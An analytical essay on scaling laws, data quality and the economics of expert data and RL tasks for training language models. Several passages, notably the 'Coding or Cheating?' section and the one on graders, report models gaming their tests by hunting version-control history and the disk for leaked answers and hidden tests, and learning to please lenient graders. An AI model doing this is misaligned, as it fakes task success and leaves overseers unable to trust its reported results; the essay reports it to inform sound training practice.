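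Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a laboratory with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more text. Earlier advice was that a laboratory with ten times as much compute should train a model 5.5 times as large on 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and the amount of text should grow at the same rate. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly outperformed Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens with a similar amount of compute.

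The published exponents were α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the results from a chart and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their corrected exponents are α = 0.35 and β = 0.37, close enough to treat as equal.

### The elasticity the law implies

If both exponents equal α, the reducible loss is

L − E = A × N^(−α) + B × D^(−α)

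Raising both sides to the power −1/α gives

(L − E)^(−1/α) = [A × N^(−α) + B × D^(−α)]^(−1/α)

The left side rises as the loss falls, so it can serve as a measure of model quality. The right side is a CES function of parameters and text with ρ = −α. Since ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, it follows that

σ = 1/(1 + α)

With α = 0.34, σ is about 0.75. Any other measure that rises as the loss falls would give the same answer, because σ depends only on which combinations of N and D produce equal losses. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) derives the same formula and gets 0.76 from the average of the original exponents. The corrected exponents give 0.74.

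Parameters and text are therefore fairly weak complements. We can use the corrected fit to calculate what would happen to a model like Chinchilla if its developer had more compute but no more text. In the table, "balanced growth" means that parameters and text grow at the same rate, and "fixed text" means that all the extra compute goes into parameters.

| Compute, as a multiple of Chinchilla's | Reducible loss with balanced growth | Reducible loss with fixed text | Balanced compute increase that would do as well as fixed text |
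|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.104 | 0.112 | 7 |
| 100 | 0.069 | 0.092 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 0.030 | 0.079 | 48 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.075 | about 60 |

If the amount of text stays fixed, a tenfold increase in compute loses only about a third of its value, and a hundredfold increase loses four-fifths. No amount of compute spent on a larger model can achieve more than a 60-fold increase balanced between model size and text. This ceiling is low because text accounts for nearly half of the reducible loss at the start, so text, unlike expert data, is not a small input.

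These are extrapolations, and the law is least accurate when parameters and text are badly out of balance. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, fitted it to two large sets of training runs and found errors of up to several per cent at the extremes. Increasing parameters and text together lowered the loss by more than the separate terms predict. Their improved version raises the whole reducible loss to a power, k:

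L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

On their own set of runs, this cut the average error for the largest held-out models from 5.2 to 0.7 per cent. The power k does not directly affect σ, because it leaves the trade-off between N and D unchanged, but adding it changes the fitted exponents. The new exponents imply a σ of about 0.74 on one set of runs and about 0.6 on the other. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also found that the original law's predictions get worse as it is extrapolated to more compute.

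The law's 0.75 does not give the missing σ for compute and expert data, because the law compares the size of a model with the amount of text it reads. Compute is not a separate input, since both a larger model and more text require it. *How Much Is a Dataset Worth?* (2026) also points out that such laws value data only by its quantity. A token from a spam page counts as much as one from a banker's merger model. If 0.75 did apply, losing three quarters of the data in the CES example with a 5 per cent share for data would reduce output by only 8 per cent, which would support Greenblatt.

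Estimates for a laboratory's other inputs do not settle the matter either. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated σ between research compute and researchers' work at 2.58 when compute was measured as a total, and at about −0.1, effectively zero, when it was measured in experiments at the scale of frontier models. Researchers and compute are thus either easy substitutes or almost perfect complements, depending on how compute is measured, and neither estimate covers the people who write training tasks.

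### Reading the same text again

A laboratory that runs short of text can also train on it more than once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained about 400 models to test how well this works (*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, 2023). A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5 per cent higher than that of an identical model trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

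Each further pass adds less. If U is the number of different tokens and R is the number of repeats after the first pass, their formula for the equivalent amount of fresh text is

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

"Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" estimated R*, the constant that sets how quickly repeated text loses value, at about 15. At that value, four passes over a text are worth as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much new text. Sixteen passes are worth 10.5 times as much, and unlimited passes only 16 times. Surplus parameters lose value even faster than repeated text, so a laboratory with limited text should put most of its extra compute into more passes rather than a larger model.

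The method can use a great deal of compute. With 100 million tokens, the lowest loss came from a model with 20 to 60 times the usual number of parameters and a similar increase in passes, which required about 7,000 times the compute of normal training. The loss was less than half that of a single pass. Going further made the model worse, though Muennighoff and colleagues expect that better safeguards against memorising the text could prevent this.

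In the same study, mixing Python code into the training text roughly doubled the effective number of tokens, even for tasks that involved only ordinary language. A shortage of one kind of text is therefore less serious if models can learn some of the same skills from another kind.

### When public text runs out

Muennighoff and colleagues cited a forecast that high-quality English text would run out by 2024. Models have kept improving since then. Epoch AI later estimated, in 2024, that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text and that the largest training runs would use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. Patel puts current training sets at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which suggests that the largest may already be close to that limit.

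Progress would not stop suddenly at the limit. An extra ordinary web page is worth almost nothing to a laboratory until it wants more text than exists. Extra text then becomes valuable, but the laboratory can still repeat the text it has, train larger models or have models generate new material.

Hao and Merrill calculated how a profit-maximising company should respond to a fixed supply of text. They assume for simplicity that σ is zero, so a larger model is useless without more text. Cheaper chips then reduce spending on training, because the company trains the same model for less money. They cite Epoch AI trends showing that training compute has been growing fivefold a year, while the number of operations a dollar buys has grown only 1.37-fold. Under their assumptions, a company that was short of text would be wasting money if it increased compute that quickly.

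Training compute may have grown because laboratories still have enough text, or because extra compute remains useful without it. The second explanation is plausible because Hao and Merrill estimate σ at 0.76 rather than zero. Their model also leaves out competition and reinforcement learning, for which laboratories now want a lot of compute. The growth in training compute is therefore weak evidence that text is plentiful, but it is evidence against a severe bottleneck.

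### Testing seven years of recipes and text

The Chinchilla law holds the quality of text fixed. In the experiment that the Dwarkesh Podcast published in September 2026, Patel and a co-author, Han, tested how much that quality had improved. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one public model recipe (the model's design and training method) and one public text collection. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to OLMo-2's, and the collections from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb.

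They trained small models on combinations of the two, using between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ operations. For each combination, they looked for the best balance between model size and amount of text. Losses on different collections are not comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice.

A compute multiplier is the amount of compute an older recipe or text collection used to reach a score, divided by the smallest amount with which a newer one could match it. The 12.0-fold gain from better text and the 3.7-fold gain from better recipes compare 2025 with 2019 at 10¹⁹ operations.

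They also trained all 49 combinations of recipe and text at about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. Predicting each score as the sum of one number for the recipe and one for the text explained 88 per cent of the variation, so better text helped about as much with an old recipe as with a new one. The remaining 12 per cent includes random noise, since they trained each combination only once.

The multipliers look less independent. Multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 gives 44, but when Patel and Han changed the recipe and the text together, efficiency improved by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Either the two gains overlap considerably or the separate multipliers are imprecise, so the experiment does not show exactly how much of pre-training progress came from data.

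Patel and Han give several reasons why their result may not hold for frontier models:

- Small models have little capacity, so what they read matters a great deal. A large model may be able to learn from good text even when it also reads a lot of bad text.
- Strict filtering leaves less text. A large model would have to read it dozens of times, which may be worse than reading a larger collection of lower average quality.
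- Much of the work on models was meant to make large training runs possible at all, by keeping them stable and within the limits of memory. A test on small models gives no credit for this.
- They tuned the training settings only to a limited extent, so the multiplier for recipes is less certain than their error bars suggest.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* mentions current training runs of about 10²⁶ operations, ten million times the largest in the experiment. It also describes a paper, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which claims that filtering helps when compute is limited but that it is best not to filter when there is enough compute. If so, much of the 12-fold gain could disappear at the frontier.

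Some evidence from larger runs suggests that the benefit of better data does not disappear quickly with scale. DataComp-LM, a 2024 study of web datasets, used runs of between 10²⁰ and 10²² operations and reported a tenfold efficiency gain for its best collection. Most older collections were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency. These runs were still thousands of times smaller than current frontier runs.

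### Better data or better algorithms?

Patel and Han's result seems to conflict with *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which attributes most of the gain in pre-training efficiency to two changes in algorithms. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues set out to explain an estimate from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given loss fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

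Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most saved less than half the compute, and together the ones they tested gave a gain of less than tenfold. They then compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8-fold at one level of performance to 29-fold at a better one, and they extrapolate it to 352-fold at 2023 levels of compute.

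The other large gain, which they estimated at 3.7-fold, came from switching to the balance between parameters and text that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes made up 88 per cent of the 3,360-fold total gain that could be accounted for.

The two studies conflict much less than their headlines suggest, because each held fixed most of what the other found to be important. Patel and Han started with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so their comparison leaves out the switch from LSTMs. They also found the best balance of parameters and text for every recipe, including the old ones, which removes the other large gain. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on datasets.

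The two studies largely agree where they overlap. Patel and Han found a 3.7-fold gain from six years of changes to transformer recipes. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports a gain of about 3.5-fold from three such changes on a model with 165 million parameters. Once the transformer existed, better text probably did more for small models than further changes to the recipe.

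Neither study is strong evidence about the largest models. Gundlach and colleagues' models had at most 29 million parameters, and their 352-fold figure requires extrapolating the LSTM's performance to more than 100,000 times the compute they tested. They also measured loss, which does not always reflect much of what better data does. A dataset with more worked mathematics could make a model far more useful without improving its ability to predict ordinary web pages.

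Algorithmic gains that grow with scale are also hard to separate from gains due to compute. The transformer would have saved much less compute without larger training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have looked for algorithms that work well at large scale partly because they expected compute to grow. If compute had been scarce, they might have found different ones. The same could be true of data, since researchers had little reason to learn to do without web text while it was plentiful.

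The researcher Beren Millidge argues that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Millidge's example is Qwen 3, which performs far better than Llama 2 although the two have almost the same design. In Millidge's view, the main difference is that Qwen 3's developers used more text and chose or generated it to teach the skills that benchmarks measure. Millidge also cites, as evidence of data's importance, the billions of dollars that laboratories spend on experts' questions, answers and RL environments.

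Unlike Patel and Han's experiment, this argument covers expert data, but it rests on Millidge's experience in the field and on comparisons in which many things changed at once. Anson Ho of Epoch AI calls it the best case for the importance of data and finds the part about synthetic data and copying from stronger models the most convincing. DistilBERT, an early model trained to imitate a larger one, kept 97 per cent of that model's capabilities with about 3 per cent of the training compute. Gains like this come from data, but other models produce most of that data.

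Ho concludes that better data and scale-dependent algorithms both matter, and doubts that either explains all the measured progress. Models improved considerably over a year in which training compute grew little. This is some evidence for the role of data, because algorithms whose advantage depends on growing compute cannot easily explain that improvement.

### Why filtered web text is poor evidence about paid experts

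A laboratory that filters the web selects from existing pages, so it pays mainly for researchers' time and compute. It could make the same 12-fold gain without paying experts to write new pages, so a freeze on expert spending would not eliminate that gain.

The finding fits Greenblatt's view at least as well as Patel's, because Greenblatt counts better ways of selecting text as research. Patel and Han accept that automated researchers could speed up progress in selection, but point out that selection is using up a limited stock of good pages. New material from experts could become more valuable once the best selection is known, but the experiment didn't include any.

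The benchmarks would probably miss much of the value of expert data. One of the collections, the Pile, contains medical papers, legal opinions, patents and computer code, much of it written by experts. Models trained on it scored worse than models trained on the ordinary web pages in OpenWebText. Patel and Han think this is because easy questions in ordinary English test little of what a model learns from a patent or a legal opinion. A laboratory that wants its AI to build financial models of mergers would rank the two collections differently.

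One web page can usually replace another, but expert tasks could be much harder to replace, because the web may contain no substitute for a banker's rubric. A few expert tasks could also be enough, because pre-training has already taught the model most of the underlying skills. Testing this would require changing the amount of expert data while keeping the pre-trained model and the compute fixed. Patel and Han list the value of new, high-quality data in post-training among the questions they leave open.

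## What expert data adds in post-training

In post-training, researchers can train a pre-trained model on examples or tasks made by people and measure how much it improves. They report large gains from small datasets in most published experiments of this kind.

### InstructGPT

OpenAI ran an influential early test on GPT-3, which could continue almost any text but often failed to do what users asked. The company used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts and ranked the models' answers to about 33,000. A separate model learned from the rankings to predict which answers people would prefer, and its scores then guided reinforcement learning on 31,000 unlabelled prompts.

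OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the answers of a 175-billion-parameter version to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time. Post-training this larger version took about 65 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day), compared with 3,640 to train GPT-3 itself, so it added less than 2 per cent to the compute.

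The choice of data mattered too. OpenAI also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two large public collections of language tasks. On prompts from OpenAI's customers, people preferred those models' answers less than a third of the time over answers from a model trained only on the contractors' demonstrations.

The contractors mostly taught GPT-3 to use abilities it already had. InstructGPT could follow instructions about computer code and in languages other than English, although the contractors' data contained very little of either. But reinforcement learning made it worse at some public tests of reading comprehension and translation, so OpenAI had to mix in more ordinary pre-training to limit the damage. The experiment therefore shows that a little human data can make a model far more useful, but it does not show that such data can keep extending the model's abilities.

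### Gains from a few hundred or a few thousand tasks

More recent experiments use harder tasks and more specialised people. The data seller Surge has published several. In each, its researchers trained an openly released model with reinforcement learning on Surge's own tasks and compared the result with the original.

One study used the rubrics that Surge described building in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*. Each prompt sets many requirements at once, as in a work schedule that has to suit several people, and the median rubric has 19 criteria. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated customer-support organisation with 23 tools for training. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) used 1,000 tasks in real code repositories and 700 tasks that a model completes by typing commands. *What RL on Expert-Built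 Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (Mehta and Chen, 2026) trained five copies of one model, each on a different dataset.

| Experiment | Expert-made material | Model | Gain on similar tasks (percentage points) | Gain on other tasks (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mehta and colleagues, rubrics | About 900 prompts | Qwen3-4B | 15.5 | 8.4 and 10.1 |
| Mehta and colleagues, customer support | One simulated organisation | GLM 4.6 | 11.4 | 4.5 to 7.4 |
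| Mehta and colleagues, coding | 1,700 tasks | Kimi K2.7 Code | 4.7 and 14.6 | 7.6 to 20.0 |
| Mehta and Chen | Five datasets, sizes not given | Nemotron 3.5 Super | 4.5 to 13.8 | 8.0 in one test outside the trained field |

Some of these gains are less certain than they look. The 20-point gain in coding comes from a benchmark with only 20 tasks, of which the model solved one before training and five afterwards. In the rubric experiment, the small model met 73.4 per cent of the criteria after training, almost the same as a Qwen model with about 60 times as many parameters and no such training. But the larger model uses only 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each token, so it needs only about five or six times as much compute per token. The rubric result also comes from a single training run.

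Mercor reports similar results. Foody, Vidgen and Robinson (2026) found that training on fewer than 1,000 expert-labelled tasks nearly doubled an open model's score on APEX-Agents, Mercor's own test of work in banking, consulting and law. A month later, Foody, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) reported that a version of GLM 4.7 trained on almost 2,000 such tasks ranked fourth overall on the test, compared with 17th for the original model. It ranked first in corporate law, where it completed 26.6 per cent of tasks on the first attempt. Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) reports still larger improvements for a bigger Qwen model.

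All this evidence comes from companies that profit when laboratories buy more data, and they have little reason to report a dataset that failed. Surge's experiments also compare a trained model with an untrained one, so they show that reinforcement learning on expert tasks works, but not how much worse the results would have been with cheaper tasks. A study cited by Mehta and colleagues comes closest to testing quality. It found that rubrics written by people were about 27 points more accurate than rubrics written by models when the same model did the grading.

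### What the models learn

The coding experiment helps explain why training on so few tasks can improve a model so much. Before training, the Kimi model's failures on one benchmark were mostly near misses, and the median failed attempt passed 86 per cent of the tests for the requested feature. Given one request with 20 requirements, the model built nearly everything but put two functions in the wrong place, and 16 of 137 tests failed. After training, it put them where the request specified and passed every test.

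Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model learned better working habits, such as checking every requirement and testing its assumptions, rather than new technical knowledge. This fits Greenblatt's point that skills carry over to fields with few labels. It could also mean that part of the gain comes only once, because a model that already checks its work has less to learn from the next 1,700 tasks.

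In the Nemotron experiment, such habits partly carried over from one kind of work to another. One copy of the model trained only on questions about PDF documents, yet it improved by 8.0 points at office tasks involving e-mail, spreadsheets and other business software. Another copy, trained on that kind of office work, improved by 12.7 points. The document-trained copy had learned to look for information before acting, but it also broke at least one rule in 40.0 per cent of tasks, up from 34.7 per cent. The copy trained on office work broke rules less often. Training in the relevant field therefore taught the model something beyond the general habit of looking for information first.

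Other gains largely disappeared when the conditions changed. The copy trained on charts improved by 11.2 points when it could measure the charts with code, but by only 0.2 points when it could not. The copy trained on coding did not improve on SWE-bench Verified, an older and widely used coding benchmark.

The trained Nemotron models also used 1.2 to 2.1 times as many tokens per attempt on the main benchmarks, so some of the improvement may come from using more compute on each answer. Extra compute can't fully explain Surge's results, since the trained Kimi model needed about a third fewer steps on the benchmark with the near misses.

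### More tasks or more kinds of task

Researchers have to vary the number of tasks while keeping the model fixed to find out how much each additional task is worth. The most systematic experiments use material made largely by AI because it is cheap enough to produce in bulk. They show how results depend on the number and variety of tasks, but they do not measure what an expert adds to each one.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, separated three things that a laboratory can increase: the number of environments, the number of tasks, and the number of attempts at each task in each environment. The team, which came from four universities, mainly used Qwen models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. They increased one quantity 32-fold while holding the others fixed, and fitted the formula

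L = L∞ + K × D^(−α)

Here L is the negative logarithm of the success rate, so it falls as the model succeeds more often. D is the quantity they varied, L∞ is the loss that remains however large D gets, and K and α are fitted parameters. For the 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and code, α was 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for attempts. Doubling the number of environments therefore removed about 25 per cent of the reducible loss, compared with 16 per cent for tasks and 7 per cent for attempts. The order was the same in all 21 combinations of model, training method and subject tested.

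When there were few environments, adding tasks brought almost no improvement. Outside mathematics, the largest gains came from adding new code repositories, apps or websites. Changing the tools or grader within an existing repository, app or website helped about as much as adding tasks.

These results also give a rough estimate of the elasticity of substitution (σ) between tasks and attempts, which use much of the compute for reinforcement learning. If tasks and attempts each reduce the loss through a separate term, as in the pre-training law, σ is between 1/(1 + 0.26) and 1/(1 + 0.11), or about 0.79 to 0.90, which would make them weak complements. At these values, losing three quarters of the data in the CES example with a 5 per cent share for data would reduce output by 7 or 8 per cent.

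This estimate supports Greenblatt's view, but it depends heavily on the formula. A formula that has separate terms with small exponents always gives a σ not far below one. The terms were not really separate, because extra tasks were nearly useless when environments were scarce. The experiment also did not include expert-made tasks or frontier models.

Szot, Abnar and colleagues at Apple (2026) also found that as datasets grow, new tools and databases become more valuable than further tasks using the same ones. For *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, they trained 849 models on different selections from 458,752 AI-generated tasks. A formula that accounted for the variety of tools and databases predicted the scores of the largest runs with an average error of 0.03 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.17 for one based only on the number of tasks. The models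 learned by imitating successful attempts, because reinforcement learning would have been too expensive to repeat so many times.

*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared training on 25,000 real programming-contest problems with training on 20,000 AI-made problems of four kinds. The smaller but more varied AI-made set led to better results in mathematics, which neither set covered, and made the model more likely to solve a programming problem at least once in ten attempts.

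Even new environments eventually bring smaller gains. In *Agent-World* (2026), the average score on four benchmarks rose from 18.4 to 38.5 per cent as the number of environments grew from zero to about 2,000, but it rose more slowly after the first 500. *EnvFactory* (2026) also reports diminishing returns, based on going from 50 to 75 environments helping more than going from 75 to 85. That comparison proves little because the first step added 25 environments and the second only ten.

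### How people build and check a task

In Surge's coding tasks, for example, an expert takes a real code repository, frozen at one version, and writes a request for a change. The expert also writes hidden tests that fail on the original code and pass on the expert's own solution. Other tests check that existing features still work. The model's reward is the fraction of the new tests it passes, or zero if it breaks an existing feature.

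Partial credit of this kind saves compute. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task it completes 5 per cent of the time. All eight will fail about 66 per cent of the time (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66), and if the grader rewards only complete success, the model will learn nothing from them. A grader that gives partial credit can rank the failed attempts, so the model still learns something.

Next, the builders have to make sure the model cannot cheat. Barber and Denain's interviewees considered this the most important part of quality. A model might search for a published solution or find a later version of the repository that already contains the change. Fixing such loopholes takes many rounds of testing. If the model never succeeds, the task may be impossible, so the builders may have another expert try it without seeing the solution. One interviewee suggested replacing a task once the model succeeds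 in about 70 per cent of attempts.

Several interviewees said a task costs between $200 and $2,000. Complex software tasks can cost $20,000, but this is rare. Environments cost extra. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a product such as the workplace chat service Slack. If that copy supports 300 tasks, it adds $1,000 to the cost of each. A laboratory that wants exclusive use pays four to five times as much as one that shares the material with competitors.

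One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts was not especially hard, but managing them and checking their work was. Another said this difficulty kept their company from earning more. Such firms seem to be short of good supervision rather than experts. This is a narrower version of Patel's concern, and paying experts more per hour would do little to solve it.

### Do cheap tasks waste expensive compute?

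Training a model on a task also takes a great deal of compute. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, explains that a model gets feedback on every token in pre-training, whereas in reinforcement learning it may have to produce thousands or even millions of tokens before it gets a score.

The founders of Mechanize, the environment company at the centre of Google's later deal, used this to argue that laboratories should pay more for each task. In August 2025, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated how much compute a task would soon use:

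500,000 tokens × 64 attempts × $15 per million tokens = $480

Mechanize assumed that a laboratory would use each task in five training runs, which brings the total compute cost to $2,400 per task. It argued that because data and compute are complementary, a laboratory that paid only $100 for a task would waste much of that compute. It predicted that within about a year laboratories would pay a few thousand dollars per task and rely more on full-time experts than on automatic generation or cheap contractors. Mechanize sells this kind of task, so it has a commercial interest in the argument.

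Suppose a laboratory can choose between a $200 task and a $2,000 task, each of which needs $2,400 of compute. The total costs are then $2,600 and $4,400, so the expensive task is worth buying if it is at least 1.7 times as useful as the cheap one, even though its price is ten times as high.

The result depends on the compute estimate. The $15 was what customers paid for output from xAI's Grok 4. Erdil and colleagues used this price because a company that trains on its chips gives up the chance to sell output from them. But a laboratory might not find buyers for all of that output, and the price includes a profit margin. The table therefore also shows the result if compute costs a third as much, and if attempts are 100,000 tokens long, which was typical of frontier tasks when they wrote.

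| Assumption | Compute per task | Total cost with a $200 task | Total cost with a $2,000 task | How many times as useful the $2,000 task must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens, a third of the price | $160 | $360 | $2,160 | 6.0 |
| 100,000 tokens, full price | $480 | $680 | $2,480 | 3.6 |
| 500,000 tokens, a third of the price | $800 | $1,000 | $2,800 | 2.8 |
| 500,000 tokens, full price | $2,400 | $2,600 | $4,400 | 1.7 |

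So expensive compute does strengthen the case for expensive tasks, but it doesn't show how much a laboratory should pay. That depends on how much better a task becomes when its builders spend more on it. Suppose that spending 1 per cent more makes a task η per cent more useful. If a task costs *p* and its compute costs *c*, spending 1 per cent more on every task also means that the same budget covers p/(p + c) per cent fewer tasks. The best price is the one at which the gain and the loss are equal:

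η = p/(p + c), so p = c × η/(1 − η)

With $2,400 of compute, the best price is $2,400 if η is 0.5, about $270 if η is 0.1, and $100 if η is 0.04, so buying a $100 task is not necessarily a mistake. The calculation assumes that a laboratory can add up the usefulness of its tasks. If each task adds less than the one before, as in the experiments above, quality matters more than the formula implies.

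The formula also shows that the argument holds even if data and compute are not strong complements. With a fixed η, the best price rises in proportion to the cost of compute, as Erdil and colleagues predicted, and tasks take the same share of spending whatever compute costs. This is the Cobb-Douglas case, in which σ is one. But no amount of compute will make a task useful if its grader rewards cheating. One researcher complained to Barber and Denain about the large number of useless environments on the market, many of them faulty copies of websites. Data and compute may therefore be strong complements below a minimum standard of quality and much weaker ones above it.

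Actual budgets partly support the argument. At $2,000 per task, the $1 billion that Anthropic considered spending on environments would buy 500,000 tasks, and using $2,400 of compute on each would take $1.2 billion. At $200 per task, it would buy five million tasks, and the same compute per task would take $12 billion. That is more than the rough estimate of $10.6 billion for all of Anthropic's research compute in the year to September 2026. A laboratory with that much money for data would have to buy better tasks or use much less compute on each.

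Surge's coding experiment used far less compute. The model made eight attempts at each task, using at most 262,144 tokens per attempt. Even at Grok 4's price, those attempts would cost at most about $31 per task, while the task itself would cost at least $200 at the prices Barber and Denain reported. A weaker model can evidently learn a lot from a good task with little compute. A frontier model may need many more attempts because it has already learned the easier lessons.

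### The value of the latest doubling

Frontier laboratories have been buying expert data for years, so a large gain from a model's first 1,700 tasks is weak evidence of what they would lose by buying less. In January, Mercor described its training trend as nearly linear and took this as a sign that more data would keep helping. But a steady rise in score during one training run can come from more practice as well as more tasks. Measuring the effect of data alone would require comparing runs that used the same compute on datasets of different sizes.

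OpenAI's models also do not show how much improvement comes from compute and how much from data. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o. If so, most of the large improvement across these models came after pre-training. Kourabi and Patel attribute it to more compute for reinforcement learning, but a laboratory that increases that compute also needs more tasks to use it on.

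Greenblatt imagines cutting the data to a quarter, and the experiments closest to this suggest a modest loss. *MolmoWeb* (2026) trained an agent to use websites by imitating examples, some from people and some from AI systems. Training on a tenth of the dataset gave 85 to 90 per cent of the full performance. The human examples brought only small and inconsistent gains, though there were fewer of them and they differed in style from the rest. A study by He and colleagues found that doubling the number of environments from 256, tasks from 10,240 or attempts from eight changed the success rate by less than 2 percentage points.

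A small drop in a benchmark score can still represent a large loss of progress, because the last few points may take a lot of compute to regain. These experiments also add more data of much the same kind and test the model on a fixed set of skills. A frontier lab that doubles its spending may instead use the money to enter new fields, such as law or chip design, whose value an existing benchmark would not measure.

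A laboratory could directly measure what expert data adds by training copies of its latest model on all, half and a quarter of its expert tasks, with equal compute. It could then find how much extra compute the copies trained on fewer tasks need to match the copy trained on all of them. Chinese buyers run a simpler version of this test when they compare results with and without an individual dataset. No frontier laboratory appears to have published such a comparison for its own expert data.

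## What can replace expert labour

A laboratory short of expert data, or wanting to pay less for it, can look for the same training signal elsewhere. A program can check some answers, and a model can grade others or write whole tasks. A company that has fallen behind can copy a stronger model. Skills that a model learns in a field with plenty of data may also carry over to a field with little.

### Programs that check answers

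An automatic check replaces the expert who would otherwise judge every attempt. In mathematics, for example, a proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step is valid. People still have to state the theorem, or write the tests for a programming task, but a model can then make a million attempts without an expert reading any of them.

This works best when an answer is hard to find and easy to check. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, written by the mathematician Terence Tao in July 2026, discusses a counterexample to a long-standing conjecture in algebra. The counterexample came from work with Anthropic's model Fable. Tao noted that it was extremely quick to verify, although brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. On the Dwarkesh Podcast a month later, Patel said that AI's progress in mathematics made it much easier to imagine rapid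 progress in any other field with a reliable check.

AI models have also improved quickly at coding. Mehta and colleagues found that Kimi K2.7 Code, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, solved none of the 66 command-line tasks in the Terminal-Bench 4 benchmark. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7 per cent for the model the company released in October 2026. The newer model is about three times as large, so better training explains only part of the difference. Moonshot credits reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields, but it does not say how many experts helped build the tasks.

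Existing software can replace the expert who writes the tests. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* describes a benchmark from Meta in which an agent gets a program that it can run but not read, and has to write new code that behaves the same way. Another agent writes the tests and keeps only those that the original program passes and a dummy program fails. Nobody has to decide what the right behaviour is, because the original program defines it. But the method still relies on earlier expert work, since the originals include SQLite and FFmpeg, which took skilled programmers many years to write.

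A model can also pass a test without solving the problem. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave frontier models coding tasks in an environment where the answer could not leak. Nearly every model still searched for it, especially on the hardest problems. They looked through the project's history for the real fix, then the files where the version-control system stores old code, then the whole disk for hidden tests. Gui argues that they learned this in training environments that did leak answers. If so, a careless automatic check not only wastes compute but also teaches models to look for leaked answers, and laboratories still need people who can find the leaks before the models do.

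Tests also miss much of what makes code good. For Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), open-source maintainers wrote criteria for changes they would accept. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5 per cent on FrontierCode and 66.4 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4. The tasks differ, so the gap is only suggestive, but Cognition says models still have trouble working out what users want and respecting unwritten constraints.

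### Models that grade

When no program can check an answer, a model can apply an expert's rubric about as well as another expert can, at least in investment banking. Handshake's model grader agreed with the bankers slightly more often than the bankers agreed with each other.

Writing the criteria is harder to automate. *Autodata* (2026) used models to write both the questions and the rubrics, then trained a model with 4 billion parameters on about 1,300 examples, with Kimi K2.6 grading its answers. Its score on one test set rose from 0.63 to 0.73 when the examples were generated by a simple method, and to 0.77 when an agent generated them by a more elaborate one. However, the test questions and rubrics came from the same AI systems as the training data. The small model learned to meet criteria written by AI, and an expert might not have rated its new answers any higher.

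Grading errors matter most on hard tasks. Suppose a model succeeds in 2 per cent of its attempts, and the grader wrongly passes 5 per cent of the failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, 20 are correct and 49 are failures that pass, so 71 per cent of the attempts rewarded in training are wrong. If the model succeeded half the time, only 5 per cent of the attempts rewarded by the same grader would be wrong. A grader that works well today can therefore become harmful when the laboratory moves to harder tasks.

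Training also makes a grader's errors more common. If the grader tends to pass long, confident answers, the model learns to write them, and the grader is then wrong more often than when it was first compared with experts. Someone who knows the subject has to keep reading samples and correcting the criteria, as Surge's expert did with the poem and its alliteration.

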